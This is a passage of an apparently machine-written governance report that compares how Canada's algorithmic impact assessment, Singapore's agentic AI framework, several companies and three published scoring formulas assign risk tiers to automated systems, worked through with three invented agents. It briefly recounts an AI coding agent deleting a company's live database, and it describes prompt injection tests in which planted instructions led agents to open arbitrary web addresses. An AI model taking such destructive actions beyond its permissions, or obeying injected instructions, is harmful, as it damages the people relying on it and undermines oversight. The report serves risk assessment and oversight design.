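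The 52 points for impact cover every question about reversibility, duration, rights, health and money. A system that scored all 52 and nothing elsewhere would reach 31%, which is Level II. Even the maximum scores for impact, the decision and data together total 115 points, or 68%, which is Level III. Level IV requires nearly 130 points, so a system must also score points in other areas, such as who built it or how hard its algorithm is to explain. Real systems with serious effects would usually pick up some of those points, but a simple, well-documented program could make irreversible decisions about people's lives and stay below Level IV.

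### What the deduction for safeguards does

A system with a raw score of 90 has 53% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III. If the department has 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system moves to Level II. A person then no longer has to make the final decision, and the deputy head no longer has to approve the system. Under the 2023 text, the requirements for training courses and published documentation on how the system works also no longer apply. The department still has to consult one outside expert and notify clients.

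With 61 mitigation points, the same system would stay in Level III. One point can therefore determine whether a person has to make the final decision, and some points are easy to earn. In an older version of the questionnaire, departments got a point for preparing a concept case for the government's architecture review board.

The deduction never lowers a system by more than one level. It moves raw scores of roughly 86 to 100 from Level III to Level II, and those of roughly 128 to 150 from Level IV to Level III. A system with good mitigation answers therefore reaches Level IV only if its raw score is above about 150, or 89% of the maximum.

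There is a reasonable case for giving some credit for safeguards. A department that tests its data, keeps good records and lets clients appeal probably makes fewer lasting mistakes, and the prospect of a lower level gives it a reason to do these things. But the deduction is the same whichever safeguards earn it, and many of them do nothing to make an error easier to undo. Good records, for example, may help someone notice that an applicant was wrongly refused a benefit, but they don't get the applicant that benefit. In the older version, 2 of the 46 available points were for having a process for clients to challenge a decision, and 2 were for letting staff override the system. Most of the rest were for documentation, audit trails, consultation and privacy measures.

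A better rule would give credit only for measures that reduce the harm left after repair. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions did this, and a department could do the same by waiting for an appeal to finish before a refusal takes effect. Engineers who follow IEC 61508 are stricter, since they rate the hazard before they count any protection.

Safeguards that a department enters in the questionnaire affect the score, and the level can change whenever the department completes a new assessment. The Secretariat writes in its instructions that implementing the required measures "does not alter the impact level", but this refers to the duties that follow from the level.

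Human involvement can also lower the score through the type of automation. In the older version, a system that only supports an official's decision got 2 points for this, and a fully automated one presumably got more. A department could reach Level II partly by keeping an official in the process, although Level II doesn't require one. If it then removed the official, it would have to update the assessment because the system's function would have changed. As long as departments follow this rule, they can't remove the official and keep a score that depended on the official's involvement.

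### How little reversibility counts

The Secretariat publishes maximum points for each area but not for each question. Published assessments give some of the missing figures. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance system used the older version 0.10.0. Answering that impacts would be "reversible" added 1 point, as did answering that they would be brief.

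The reversibility question has four options: reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse and irreversible. If each step adds a point, which seems likely but is only a guess, an irreversible decision gets 4 points, 3 more than a fully reversible one. Those 4 points would be 2.4% of the current 169-point total. The insurance system got 4 points for using data from several sources and another 4 for connecting to other IT systems, although these features describe complexity more than harm.

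The insurance system's raw score was 30, of which 18 points came from questions about data. The impact questions, including those on reversibility and duration, added 9 points. The system's mitigation score of 29 was too low for a deduction, and it was rated Level I.

This leaves a large gap between the definitions and the scoring. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* stated that impact levels "are distinguished based on criteria of reversibility and expected duration". The current page, dated May 2026, says only that levels "also vary" with duration and reversibility, along with context and data. The 2024 slides explain that the directive was changed in the same way to "more accurately reflect the assessment areas in the AIA", the questionnaire. The Secretariat therefore brought the definitions closer to the score. Changing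 the score instead would have been better for anyone who wants tiers based on reversibility.

Other changes bring the questionnaire closer to measuring the cost of error. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) adds a question about the impact on people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks. It also adds a question about the share of clients to whom the system will apply, which is a rough measure of blast radius. Departments now consider the impacts a decision *could* have on people's rights, health and finances, rather than the impacts it would *likely* have, a change that matters for rare but severe errors. The reversibility question keeps its wording and concerns the decision in general. Because a correct decision can be as irreversible as a mistaken one, the answer is a poor guide to how easily someone could repair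 a mistake.

### Unknown answers and the incentive to score low

The current instructions tell departments to "select the lowest score option" when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but incautious for risk questions. A team that has never looked into whether its decisions can be reversed would answer "reversible" and get the same score as a team that had checked and found that they can be.

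The rule rewards departments for leaving answers unknown. Such gaps in knowledge can be dangerous, as at PocketOS, where nobody knew that a stray token could delete the live database. Giving unknown answers the highest score instead would give departments a reason to find out. But many answers really are unknown early in a project, so almost everything might start at a high level. The Secretariat could keep the lenient rule for the first assessment and reverse it for the one before launch, when the department should know what it has built. The 2025 revision does offer "unsure" as an answer to a few questions, such as whether the training data contain biases, and requires an explanation, but the reversibility question has no such option.

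Departments also have reasons to choose low-scoring answers even when they know the right ones. They assess their own systems, and a higher level brings more work, more senior approval and perhaps a requirement to involve a person in every decision. *Assembling Accountability (2023)*, a report on algorithmic impact assessments in general, warns against "defaulting to self-assessment and narrow technical metrics".

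The insurance assessment shows how much room there is for judgment. Staff may need to recalculate a benefit when a claimant's circumstances change, which happens in about 300,000 cases a year. Employment and Social Development Canada planned to use a statistical model to predict which recalculations would change nothing, so it could close those cases and have staff work on the rest. The department says the model identifies cases with no change "at a rate of 90%". This could mean that a tenth of the closed cases should have led to a change, or that the model misses a tenth of the cases it could safely close. The department says the worst outcome is that someone entitled to a higher benefit doesn't get it.

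The department rated the economic impact as little to none, and the effects as reversible and brief. Paying the missing money later would repair much of the harm, but someone has to notice the error first. A claimant who never learns that a recalculation was due has little reason to ask for one. Staff randomly check cases that the model expects to stay the same, so they may catch some errors. Asked on the form to explain its reversibility and duration answers, the department wrote that the model would reduce the backlog and free staff for important cases. That benefit has no bearing on whether the model's mistakes can be undone.

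The department gave two contradictory answers. It said that the system would connect with other IT systems, which raised its risk score, and also that the information stayed in a closed system with no outside connections, which raised its mitigation score.

Small changes in such answers can affect the level. If the maximum was 126 points, as on the Secretariat's earlier page, the system scored 24%, and three more points would have put it in Level II. The department would then have needed an outside reviewer. Level I requires no peer review, so a system wrongly placed there has no peer reviewer who might notice the error. The 2024 draft has peer reviewers examine the questionnaire as well as the system, but only from Level II up. For Level I, the main protections are a senior official's approval and publication, which lets outsiders find contradictions like this one.

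### Coverage

The Government of Canada's official timeline, *Progress on AI in government*, doesn't state how many systems fall under the directive, how many have a published assessment, or how many are at each level, so it can't be used to calculate the directive's coverage. It describes the first version of a federal register of AI systems, which the government had published by late November 2025. Officials compiled the register from published assessments and other sources, including access-to-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament, so the assessments alone evidently did not provide a full list of the government's AI systems.

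A useful compliance rate would count only systems that make or support administrative decisions. It would also show each level separately, since a missing assessment matters much more for a Level IV system. Dividing the number of assessments by the number of systems in the register would not give this rate, because many AI systems, such as one that transcribes meetings, make no decisions about clients and need no assessment. The directive also covers simple software that an AI register would leave out.

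Departments publish their results on the Open Government Portal. One entry covers an immigration system, released in November 2025, that helps assess applications to extend study permits. The entries show that some departments comply, but readers can't tell from them which systems are missing.

One aim of the Secretariat's fourth review was to "increase and verify" compliance. The draft would require an assistant deputy minister to approve a summary of how each system meets the directive and send it to the Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat would then publish an annual summary of what departments report. The current questionnaire page refers to a reporting duty under the same subsection number, so the government probably adopted at least the requirement to approve and send summaries. Departments would still report on their own systems, so a department that never recognised its software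 as a decision system would not send a summary.

### Reviews, critics and the government's response

The Secretariat has completed four of its periodic reviews of the directive. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, the report on the third review by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, lists peer review, contingency planning and the timing of published assessments among the challenges. After that review, in April 2023, the government widened the directive's scope and added measures on explanation, bias testing, data governance and peer review.

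The fourth review led to the June 2025 amendment, which the government says increased transparency, strengthened the accountability of senior officials and improved testing and monitoring. The 2024 slides also propose a list of unacceptable uses, such as police action against someone based only on a predicted probability of crime. Such a ban would be stricter than Level IV, where a system may still operate with the Treasury Board's approval.

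Critics outside the government have focused on both the score and the duties. The World Privacy Forum (2024) explains that the Secretariat sets each question's points by judging how significant it is relative to the others. It warns that when such measurements are misused, governance tools may not achieve what people want them to. Reversibility is a good example, since it has little weight in the score even though a reader of the definitions would expect it to dominate.

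Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, said in testimony published by openparliament.ca that departments wanted to know what standard they had to meet, but nobody had developed one. A department might know, for example, that it needs a peer review without knowing what would count as a pass. The Secretariat has since published a guide to peer review that proposes roles and good practices.

AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls for continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and mandatory safety cases, with safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a reasoned argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring one would fix a weakness of the questionnaire, because a department would have to show why an error is reversible instead of choosing an option from a list.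 Safety cases would also take far more work, so they make most sense for systems at the highest impact levels.

The amendments respond to some of these concerns by adding monitoring duties and giving departments more space to explain their answers. The revised questionnaire has 14 more risk questions and 7 more mitigation questions. But the Secretariat kept the 15% deduction, the 80% threshold and the lenient rule for unknown answers.

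### The three example agents

If a federal department ran the three example agents, the literature agent would be outside the directive as long as its memos dealt with general topics. It would need an assessment if an official used a memo to decide someone's application. Its many data sources and hard-to-explain model would then add points to its score, even though a person would still make the decision.

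The refund agent would need an assessment if clients had a legal interest in the refunds. A wrongful refusal would probably count as reversible, because the client could appeal and the department could pay later. The government's losses would hardly affect the score, apart from a question about whether fraudsters might target the system. The agent could therefore fall in Level I or II and be allowed to pay refunds on its own, even though the department couldn't recover $1 million in bad payments.

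The maintenance agent would probably have no impact level, because it makes no decisions about clients. Yet it could delete a benefits database and delay payments to everyone who depends on them. Federal security rules would still apply to it. To use the Canadian scheme for agents, an organisation would have to rate every action that can cause serious harm, including technical ones such as deleting a backup.

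## Singapore's split between the severity and the likelihood of an error

Canada's questionnaire adds together the seriousness of a decision, the sensitivity of its data and the difficulty of explaining the algorithm to produce one score. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency that regulates telecommunications and media, instead considers separately how much harm an error would do and how likely one is.

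IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) guides organisations that deploy AI agents, whether they build or buy them. The government launched it in January 2026. The latest edition, version 1.5, came out on May 20 and was updated on June 5. It incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. Rödl (2026), a professional services firm, adds that such guidance may shape industry standards and what supervisors expect.

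### Two lists of factors

IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact, which are close to $p$ and $H$ in the expected-loss formula. It lists five factors for each, and one factor appears in both lists.

| Factor | List | What raises the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Domain and use | Impact | Low tolerance for error; critical processes that depend on the agent |
| Sensitive data | Impact | Access to personal or confidential data, especially if the agent's memory lasts between sessions |
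| Scope of actions | Impact | Permission to write as well as read; a wide range of possible actions |
| Reversibility | Impact | Changes that are hard to reverse |
| External systems | Both | The agent can leak data to outside systems or overload them (impact); outside content can carry attacks (likelihood) |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Freedom to choose its own steps instead of following a set procedure |
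| Task complexity | Likelihood | Many steps, or steps that need careful analysis |
| Outside supplier | Likelihood | Little view of, or control over, how the agent works |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Several agents that interact, or feedback loops |

IMDA added system complexity as a risk factor in version 1.5, and treats it mainly as making errors more likely rather than more severe. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), an academic assessment, describes IMDA's risk classification as focusing on the negative consequences of a malfunction. That description fits IMDA's list of harms, such as data breaches and unauthorised actions, but half of the risk factors concern likelihood.

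Listing external systems twice is reasonable because attacks can come in through them and data can leak out. An agent that reads web pages may pick up malicious instructions even if it can't send anything out, and one that sends records to a supplier's software may leak them even if nobody attacks it.

The reversibility factor is narrower than the definition this report uses for tiers. IMDA applies it only to agents that can modify data or systems, so the sensitive-data factor would have to capture the risk that a read-only agent leaks a medical record. IMDA gives scheduling a meeting as an example of an action that is easy to reverse, and contrasts it with sending an email to outsiders. It also warns that a change may be hard to reverse once it creates obligations, as a contract or a sale does. The factor doesn't cover how long a repair takes or whether anyone would notice the error in time.

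IMDA's general definition of autonomy includes how much people are involved, but the factor in its list covers only how freely the agent chooses its steps. The narrower definition is better for a first assessment, because a planned human approval then can't lower the rating that justifies requiring it.

### From the lists to limits and approvals

IMDA's first step is to decide whether the job suits an agent at all, since an ordinary program with fixed rules may do it better. The organisation then sets limits on three things:

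- the tools and systems the agent can reach, which should be the minimum its task needs
- its autonomy, for example by making it follow a written procedure
- the area an error can affect, for example by running the agent in an isolated environment and having a way to take it offline.

IMDA prefers limits enforced by software to instructions in a prompt, and the SaaStr and PocketOS incidents illustrate why. Where a limit is less reliable, the organisation should add monitoring or human review. Permissions should be narrow and temporary, a rule that the stray token at PocketOS would break. People should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. After setting the limits, the organisation judges whether it can accept the remaining risk.

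It then chooses when a person must approve an action. IMDA suggests four triggers: high stakes, such as a final medical or legal decision; irreversibility, such as permanent deletions, outgoing messages and payments; unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work; and a boundary set by the user, such as a price above which the agent must ask. High stakes and irreversibility follow from the impact list. Unusual behaviour may mean an error is already under way, so this trigger can catch mistakes that nobody foresaw when filling in the lists.

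The approver should get a short request that makes the risk clear, and may have to write down a reason before deciding on a high-risk action. IMDA also wants organisations to check for approvers who almost never reject anything or who answer within seconds, because they may be approving without reading. If nobody is available to approve, the system should refuse the action.

Singapore's guidance does not make clear whether small irreversible actions always need approval. IMDA writes that checkpoints "can include" irreversible actions. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, or MDDI (2026), was stricter in a written answer to Parliament in May, saying that organisations "should not allow high stakes or irreversible actions" without human review. Read literally, this would require a person to approve every $500 refund and every email to a customer. Yet IMDA also describes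 an arrangement, adapted from Feng and co-authors' autonomy levels, in which an agent needs approval only for payments above a set amount.

### The three example agents

The ratings below are judgments, because IMDA doesn't define "high" or "low" for any factor. They leave out the supplier factor, since any of the three agents could be bought or built.

| | Literature agent | Refund agent | Maintenance agent |
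|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error | High | Low | Low |
| Sensitive data | None | Orders and payment details | All customer records |
| Scope of actions | Reads, and writes drafts | Few actions, but one pays out money | Many, including deletion |
| Reversibility | Easy | The company can't recall payments | None if the backups go too |
| **Impact** | **Low** | **Middle to high** | **Very high** |
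| Autonomy | High | Low | Depends on how closely an engineer steers it |
| Task complexity | High | Low | Middle |
| Exposure to outside content | High: any public web page | Some: customers' claims | Low, if it sees only the company's own code |
| System complexity | High: several sub-agents | Low | Low |
| **Likelihood** | **High** | **Low** | **Low to middle** |

The refund agent's impact is the hardest to rate because its large losses come from repeating a small mistake, and neither list has a factor for how often an agent repeats an action. IMDA discusses speed and volume elsewhere, as reasons people may not stop an agent in time. It also describes its lists as non-exhaustive, so a company could add repetition as a sixth impact factor, and should do so if its agent pays money.

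The literature agent is the most exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. When Google and Singapore's government tested agents that operate a computer, malicious instructions from a chatbot sometimes led an agent to open arbitrary web addresses. The literature agent has no confidential information to leak, so a similar attack would probably just spoil a memo. If the company also let it read confidential plans, an attack would be about as likely but could do far more damage.

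### Whether to reduce the damage or the error rate

A single ranking could put the literature agent in the same middle tier as the refund agent, because the literature agent errs often and the refund agent's errors are expensive. The company would know that both need attention but not what kind. Separate lists for severity and likelihood help because the two problems call for different remedies.

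With the invented figures used earlier, the maintenance agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $5 million loss, so the expected loss is $500 per task. A stricter procedure that halves the chance of error cuts the expected loss to $250, but the worst case is still $5 million. If the company instead moves the backups out of the agent's reach, the harm after repair falls to $150,000 and the expected loss to $15. Limiting the damage works much better in this example, and it also protects the company if the 1-in-10,000 estimate is wrong.

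The literature agent's errors already do little damage, so if the company changes anything, it should lower the error rate. Cutting the task from 40 steps to 20 would lower the chance of an error from 33% to about 18%, and the expected loss per memo from about $20 to $11, but that saving may not be worth an engineer's time.

The refund agent could use both remedies. Checking each claim against the order record makes a bad payment less likely. Holding refunds for a day would let someone who spots a wrong rule in the morning cancel the whole overnight batch, though it would also make honest customers wait.

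When the two remedies cost about the same, it makes sense to limit damage first, because the harm an error would do is usually easier to estimate beforehand than its likelihood. *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood* (Young, 2026) quotes Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, as saying that the kinds of errors that arise from agents "are honestly not completely well understood". Tighter permissions can limit the damage even from kinds of error that nobody has foreseen. But the agent needs permission to change the database in order to maintain it. Once the company has removed every permission the job doesn't need, it has to make errors rarer, make them easier to undo, or accept the risk.

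Making errors less severe can also make them more likely. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA recommends several agents with narrow roles instead of one all-powerful agent. This limits the damage each agent can do, but it also creates a system of interacting agents, which IMDA lists as a source of errors. A single combined score might show no change. With separate lists for severity and likelihood, the company can see that it is accepting more frequent errors in exchange for smaller ones, which is usually a good trade when the original agent could have destroyed the business.

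### How companies apply these ideas

IMDA doesn't define tiers, but some of the companies it describes have made their own. Dayos, a business automation company, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Dayos tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
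|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Changes to live systems or permissions | Nothing |

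Dayos therefore sorts requests instead of agents, and one agent works under three sets of rules. None of Dayos's three questions is about the likelihood of an error, which suits a company that wants to focus on consequences. Like Canada's levels, however, the tiers don't show where a severe but easily reversible mistake belongs.

Dayos also looks too optimistic in reasoning that Tier 1 errors do no lasting damage because every action is reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can change the password again, but it can't undo what the impostor has read in the meantime. An audit of a sample may never find the case, and the requester's confirmation doesn't help because the requester is the attacker.

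The drug company MSD sorts agents into five levels of agency, taking account of their permissions, data and human oversight. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels a review of their technical design. MSD won't enable the highest levels until software can enforce its policies while the agents run. The refund agent decides little for itself, so it might get only the light review, unless MSD gave a lot of weight to its power to make payments.

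Stability Solutions, which sells blockchain services, gives even more weight to the likelihood of an error. It runs 26 internal agents with broad access to company information, and some can act on its systems. It added special controls to an agent that answers outsiders' questions, because strangers might manipulate it. Staff check what outsiders write before it reaches the agent. However, an error by an internal agent with broad access could easily do more damage than one by the agent that deals with outsiders.

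Terminal 3, a data privacy company, caps what its payroll agent can transfer. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and hardware blocks anything above it. A similar ceiling on the refund agent's daily total would limit how much it could lose in a day, but it could still pay the wrong people within that limit.

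Even in a careful design, approvals can be poorly matched to risk. In Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can last for the whole project. Commands can do more damage than edits, so they seem to be the wrong action to give the longer permission. Tencent partly makes up for this by having CodeBuddy ask for approval again when a command looks suspicious.

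The companies supplied these accounts themselves. They report savings, such as the $121,000 a year Dayos no longer spends on software licences, but not how often their agents made mistakes before and after the controls, so the cases can't show which approach works best.

### No weights or cut-offs

IMDA gives no weights for the factors, no cut-offs between levels of risk and no rule for combining the lists. Two companies could rate an agent identically on every factor and still disagree about whether it needs a person's approval. According to Rajah & Tann Asia (2026), guidance from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency suggests setting priorities by likelihood, impact, available resources and appetite for risk, but leaves each organisation to balance them. Numerical weights would make the ratings easier to compare, but a potentially catastrophic action could then receive a low overall score because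 it rated as low risk on several other factors.

Both lists also leave out the model itself, although a more reliable model would presumably make fewer errors. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) places the framework close to an approach that governs agents' actions and holds deployers more responsible for those actions than model developers. Leaving out the model fits that approach, and it keeps a company from relaxing its controls because it has bought a better model. But the company still needs some estimate of how often its agent fails.

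Testing can supply part of that estimate. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that IMDA released a starter kit in October that builds on the framework. Testers examine the agent's result, as well as which tools it used, what data it opened and whether it kept to its permissions. A few hundred trials would give a fair estimate of an error rate like the refund agent's 3%. The company would need about 30,000 independent trials under realistic conditions, without a failure, to be 95% confident that the maintenance agent's worst failure is rarer than 1 in 10,000.

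*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) offers a formal threshold for when measures like IMDA's are enough. The threshold depends on whether people can still bear meaningful responsibility when they and highly autonomous agents influence each other in loops, not on how much an error costs. The refund agent follows a fixed procedure with no such loop, so by this threshold the measures would be enough for it, however much money it could lose.

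In May, a Member of Parliament asked what would turn the voluntary framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors, and MDDI did not say what would. In reply to a parliamentary question in July about which risk thresholds would justify regulation, MDDI (2026) said it depends on how people use the technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. By October the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks for more autonomous agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

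## Three scoring formulas applied to the same agents

IMDA leaves the weighting of its risk factors to each organisation. Some researchers have published formulas with fixed weights and cut-offs, so two people who agree on the inputs will also agree on the tier. The three formulas here give very different results for the three example agents. One ranks the refund agent last, another can put the maintenance agent in any tier, and the third puts all three agents in the top tier. The inputs are assumptions about invented agents, and changing some of them changes the result.

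### The Agency-Risk Index

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, describe a system for monitoring agents while they run. They wrote it in the model risk department of the bank Barclays, though it does not represent the bank's views. The system includes an Agency-Risk Index (ARI), which sets how closely to monitor each agent. An assessor scores the agent from 0 to 3 on twelve criteria. Four concern autonomy, four concern adaptability (how far the agent changes its behaviour in response to feedback) and four concern continuity (how much it carries over from one session to the next). Each of these three dimensions is worth up to 12 points, and the index is the share of all 36 points that the agent receives:

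$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{autonomy points} + \text{adaptability points} + \text{continuity points}}{36}$$ An index of up to 0.25 puts an agent in the lowest of four tiers, up to 0.50 in the second, up to 0.75 in the third, and anything higher in the top tier.

| Criterion | What a 3 requires | Literature agent | Refund agent | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step planning | Replans as it works and sets its own sub-goals | 3 | 1 | 2 |
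| Goal management | Creates and redefines its own goals | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Resource orchestration | Finds new resources, delegates to sub-agents | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Decision authority | Decides everything and reports afterwards | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Strategy evolution | Invents new strategies | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Performance learning | Carries lessons from one field to another | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Environmental responsiveness | Adapts to unfamiliar settings | 2 | 1 | 2 |
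| Interaction adaptation | Changes its style and personality as needed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory | Layered memory that consolidates and forgets | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Operational continuity | Keeps working over long periods | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| State complexity | Tracks layered states and prepares for later ones | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Knowledge integration | Forms abstract concepts from experience | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **21** | **7** | **15** |
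| **Index** | | **0.58** | **0.19** | **0.42** |
| **Tier** | | **Third of four** | **Lowest** | **Second of four** |

The index ranks the literature agent above both the refund agent and the maintenance agent. Even an assessor who gave the literature agent the lowest defensible score on every criterion, and the refund agent the highest, would still rank the literature agent higher, by about 12 points to 11.

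The ranking comes out this way because none of the twelve criteria measures harm. The refund agent's scores would stay the same if the company raised its limit from $500 to $50,000. The maintenance agent's scores would also stay the same if the company moved the backups out of the agent's reach, although its worst error would then do far less harm.

Wang and colleagues do consider harm in a separate example of how to respond to a violation, where they rate financial exposure (high above $100,000) and recovery complexity (high if the effects are permanent). An organisation would use these ratings to choose between closer monitoring, a halt to new plans, the loss of some tools and full isolation. The ratings help with an agent that has started to misbehave, but the agent may already have issued the refunds by then.

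The index makes more sense as a guide to how much behavioural monitoring an agent needs. MI9 monitors for problems such as shifting goals and skipped approvals, and an agent with a short fixed procedure has few opportunities for either. But the refund agent's most likely disaster is that someone enters a wrong rule. The agent would follow it perfectly, with no change in behaviour for the monitoring to detect.

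Wang and colleagues weight the three dimensions equally because each needs a different kind of oversight: authorization controls for autonomy, behavioural monitoring for adaptability, and checks on what the agent stores for continuity. This seems a better reason to keep three separate scores than to average them. An agent with full marks for autonomy and none for the other two has an index of 0.33, which puts it only in the second tier, although it may need the strictest authorization controls.

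### Impact, autonomy and tools

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, offer financial institutions a score that does include harm:

$$R = 0.6 \times (I \times A) + 0.4 \times T$$

$I$ is impact, the most harm an incorrect or manipulated output could do, scored from 1 to 10. $A$ is autonomy, scored from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). $T$ is tool risk. Each tool adds 0.5 for reading internal data, 1 for reading external data, 2.5 for making reversible changes and 5 for making irreversible ones. Narayanan and Nagaraj cap the total at 20.

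The highest possible score is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20, or 38. The top tier starts at 75% of that (28.5) and the middle tier at 40% (15.2).

| | Impact | Autonomy | Tools | Tool risk | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature agent | 3 | 5 | 19 that read public sources, 1 for drafting | 21.5, capped at 20 | 17.0 | Middle |
| Refund agent | 6 | 5 | 2 internal look-ups, 1 for payments | 6 | 20.4 | Middle |
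| Maintenance agent | 10 | 1 to 5 | 30, including 3 that can destroy the database | Capped at 20 | 14 to 38 | Lowest to top |

The refund agent's impact rating depends on what counts as one output. A rating of 6 is based on a wrong rule that costs up to $1 million overnight. If the assessor considers a single $500 refund instead, a rating of 2 is more reasonable, and the score falls to 8.4, in the lowest tier and well below the literature agent. The definition refers to "an incorrect or adversarially-induced output", which, read literally, means a single refund.

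#### What the cap on tools does

Narayanan and Nagaraj designed the cap to stop harmless tools from pushing an agent into a high tier. Their example is an agent that indexes documents with 60 read-only tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. Adding the tool weights to impact times autonomy would give it 32 points. With the cap and the formula's weights, it gets 9.2 and stays in the lowest tier. Tools can add at most 0.4 × 20 = 8 points, which is below the lowest tier's upper boundary of 15.2, so they can't move an agent out of that tier by themselves.

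In their abstract, however, Narayanan and Nagaraj make the stronger claim that tool breadth alone "can never lift an agent's tier", which is false for agents near a cut-off. If the literature agent had only four sources and its drafting tool, it would score 11.6 and be in the lowest tier. Fifteen more public sources raise its score to 17.0 and put it in the middle tier, though its worst error is still a bad memo. Their own simulation of 17 invented agents includes one that reports on a bank's capital. It gets 24 points for impact and autonomy and reaches the top tier only because its tools add 5.

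Irreversibility has a small effect on the score. A tool that makes irreversible payments adds 2 points out of 38, the same as ten tools that read internal data. If the company held refunds for a day so that staff could cancel them, the payment tool would become reversible and the refund agent's tool score would fall by one point. The assessor could also lower the impact rating, but the definition of impact doesn't mention repair. Irreversibility has a similarly small effect in Canada's questionnaire.

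#### What the score assumes about supervision

An agent with the maximum impact of 10 and the minimum autonomy of 1 gets 6 points for the two combined. Even with the worst possible tools it scores 14, which is in the lowest tier. For the maintenance agent, the full range looks like this:

| Supervision | Autonomy | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 1 | 14 | Lowest |
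| A person can step in before an action goes ahead | 2 | 20 | Middle |
| A person reviews the logs daily | 3 | 26 | Middle |
| The agent escalates exceptions only | 4 | 32 | Top |
| Nobody reviews individual actions | 5 | 38 | Top |

No agent with an autonomy score of 3 or less can reach the top tier, however much damage it could do. This limit is hard to defend for agents overseen through daily log reviews. The Cursor agent at PocketOS deleted the live database in nine seconds, and a person reading the log that evening would have discovered the deletion only after customers had started complaining.

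The low score for approved actions is more reasonable, but it depends on approvers catching most errors. Multiplying by autonomy makes an agent's impact count one fifth as much when a person approves every action as when nobody reviews them. This matches the reduction in expected loss if approvers stop 80% of errors. The maintenance agent's expected loss would then fall from $500 to $100 per task, though a single mistaken approval could still cost $5 million.

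The tier also determines how much testing an agent gets. Narayanan and Nagaraj require top-tier agents to pass tests against prompt injection and tests of extreme values in their tool calls, and to supply at least 500 samples of their reasoning as a baseline for monitoring. Lowest-tier agents need only checks on the distribution of their outputs. A maintenance agent whose every action needs approval would therefore get the lightest tests, leaving the approver as almost the only protection. An organisation could avoid this by assigning the tier with autonomy set to 5, as if the agent ran unsupervised, and then deciding how much supervision it needs.

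### TrustX and its crowded top tier

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score agents from 1 to 3 on twelve factors. They work at the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit organisation. Unlike Narayanan and Nagaraj, they number the tiers upwards, so Tier 3 is the top one. The tier depends on these rules:

- Tier 1 (low risk): every factor scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.
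- Tier 2 (medium risk): the highest factor scores 2, or the average is at least 1.5.
- Tier 3 (high risk): any factor scores 3, or the agent is at level 5 on the autonomy scale of Feng and co-authors, where the user only watches.

| Factor | What scores a 3 | Literature agent | Refund agent | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No real-time oversight | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Decision scope | Decisions for the whole organisation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
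| Temporal coupling | Continuous feedback loops | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Action authority | Full authority to execute transactions | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| System reach | Third-party or cross-domain systems | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Blast radius | The whole organisation or the public | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Persistence | Long-term memory | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | Irreversible or cascading effects | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Control authority | Directs fleets of agents | 2 | 1 | 1 |
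| Data sensitivity | Regulated or most valuable data | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Aggregation risk | Combines or infers data across sessions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Data egress paths | Several tools or external routes for data to leave | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **23** | **23** | **23** |
| **Tier** | | **Top** | **Top** | **Top** |

All three agents reach the top tier with 23 points each, an average of 1.92. The refund agent and the maintenance agent belong there because they can do widespread damage that the company can't undo. The literature agent holds no confidential data, but it scores as high because it works unsupervised, contacts outside websites and has many routes by which data could leave. The exact tie is a coincidence, and changing one or two judgments would break it, but it shows how easily harmless features can add up to as much as dangerous ones.

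#### The average never matters

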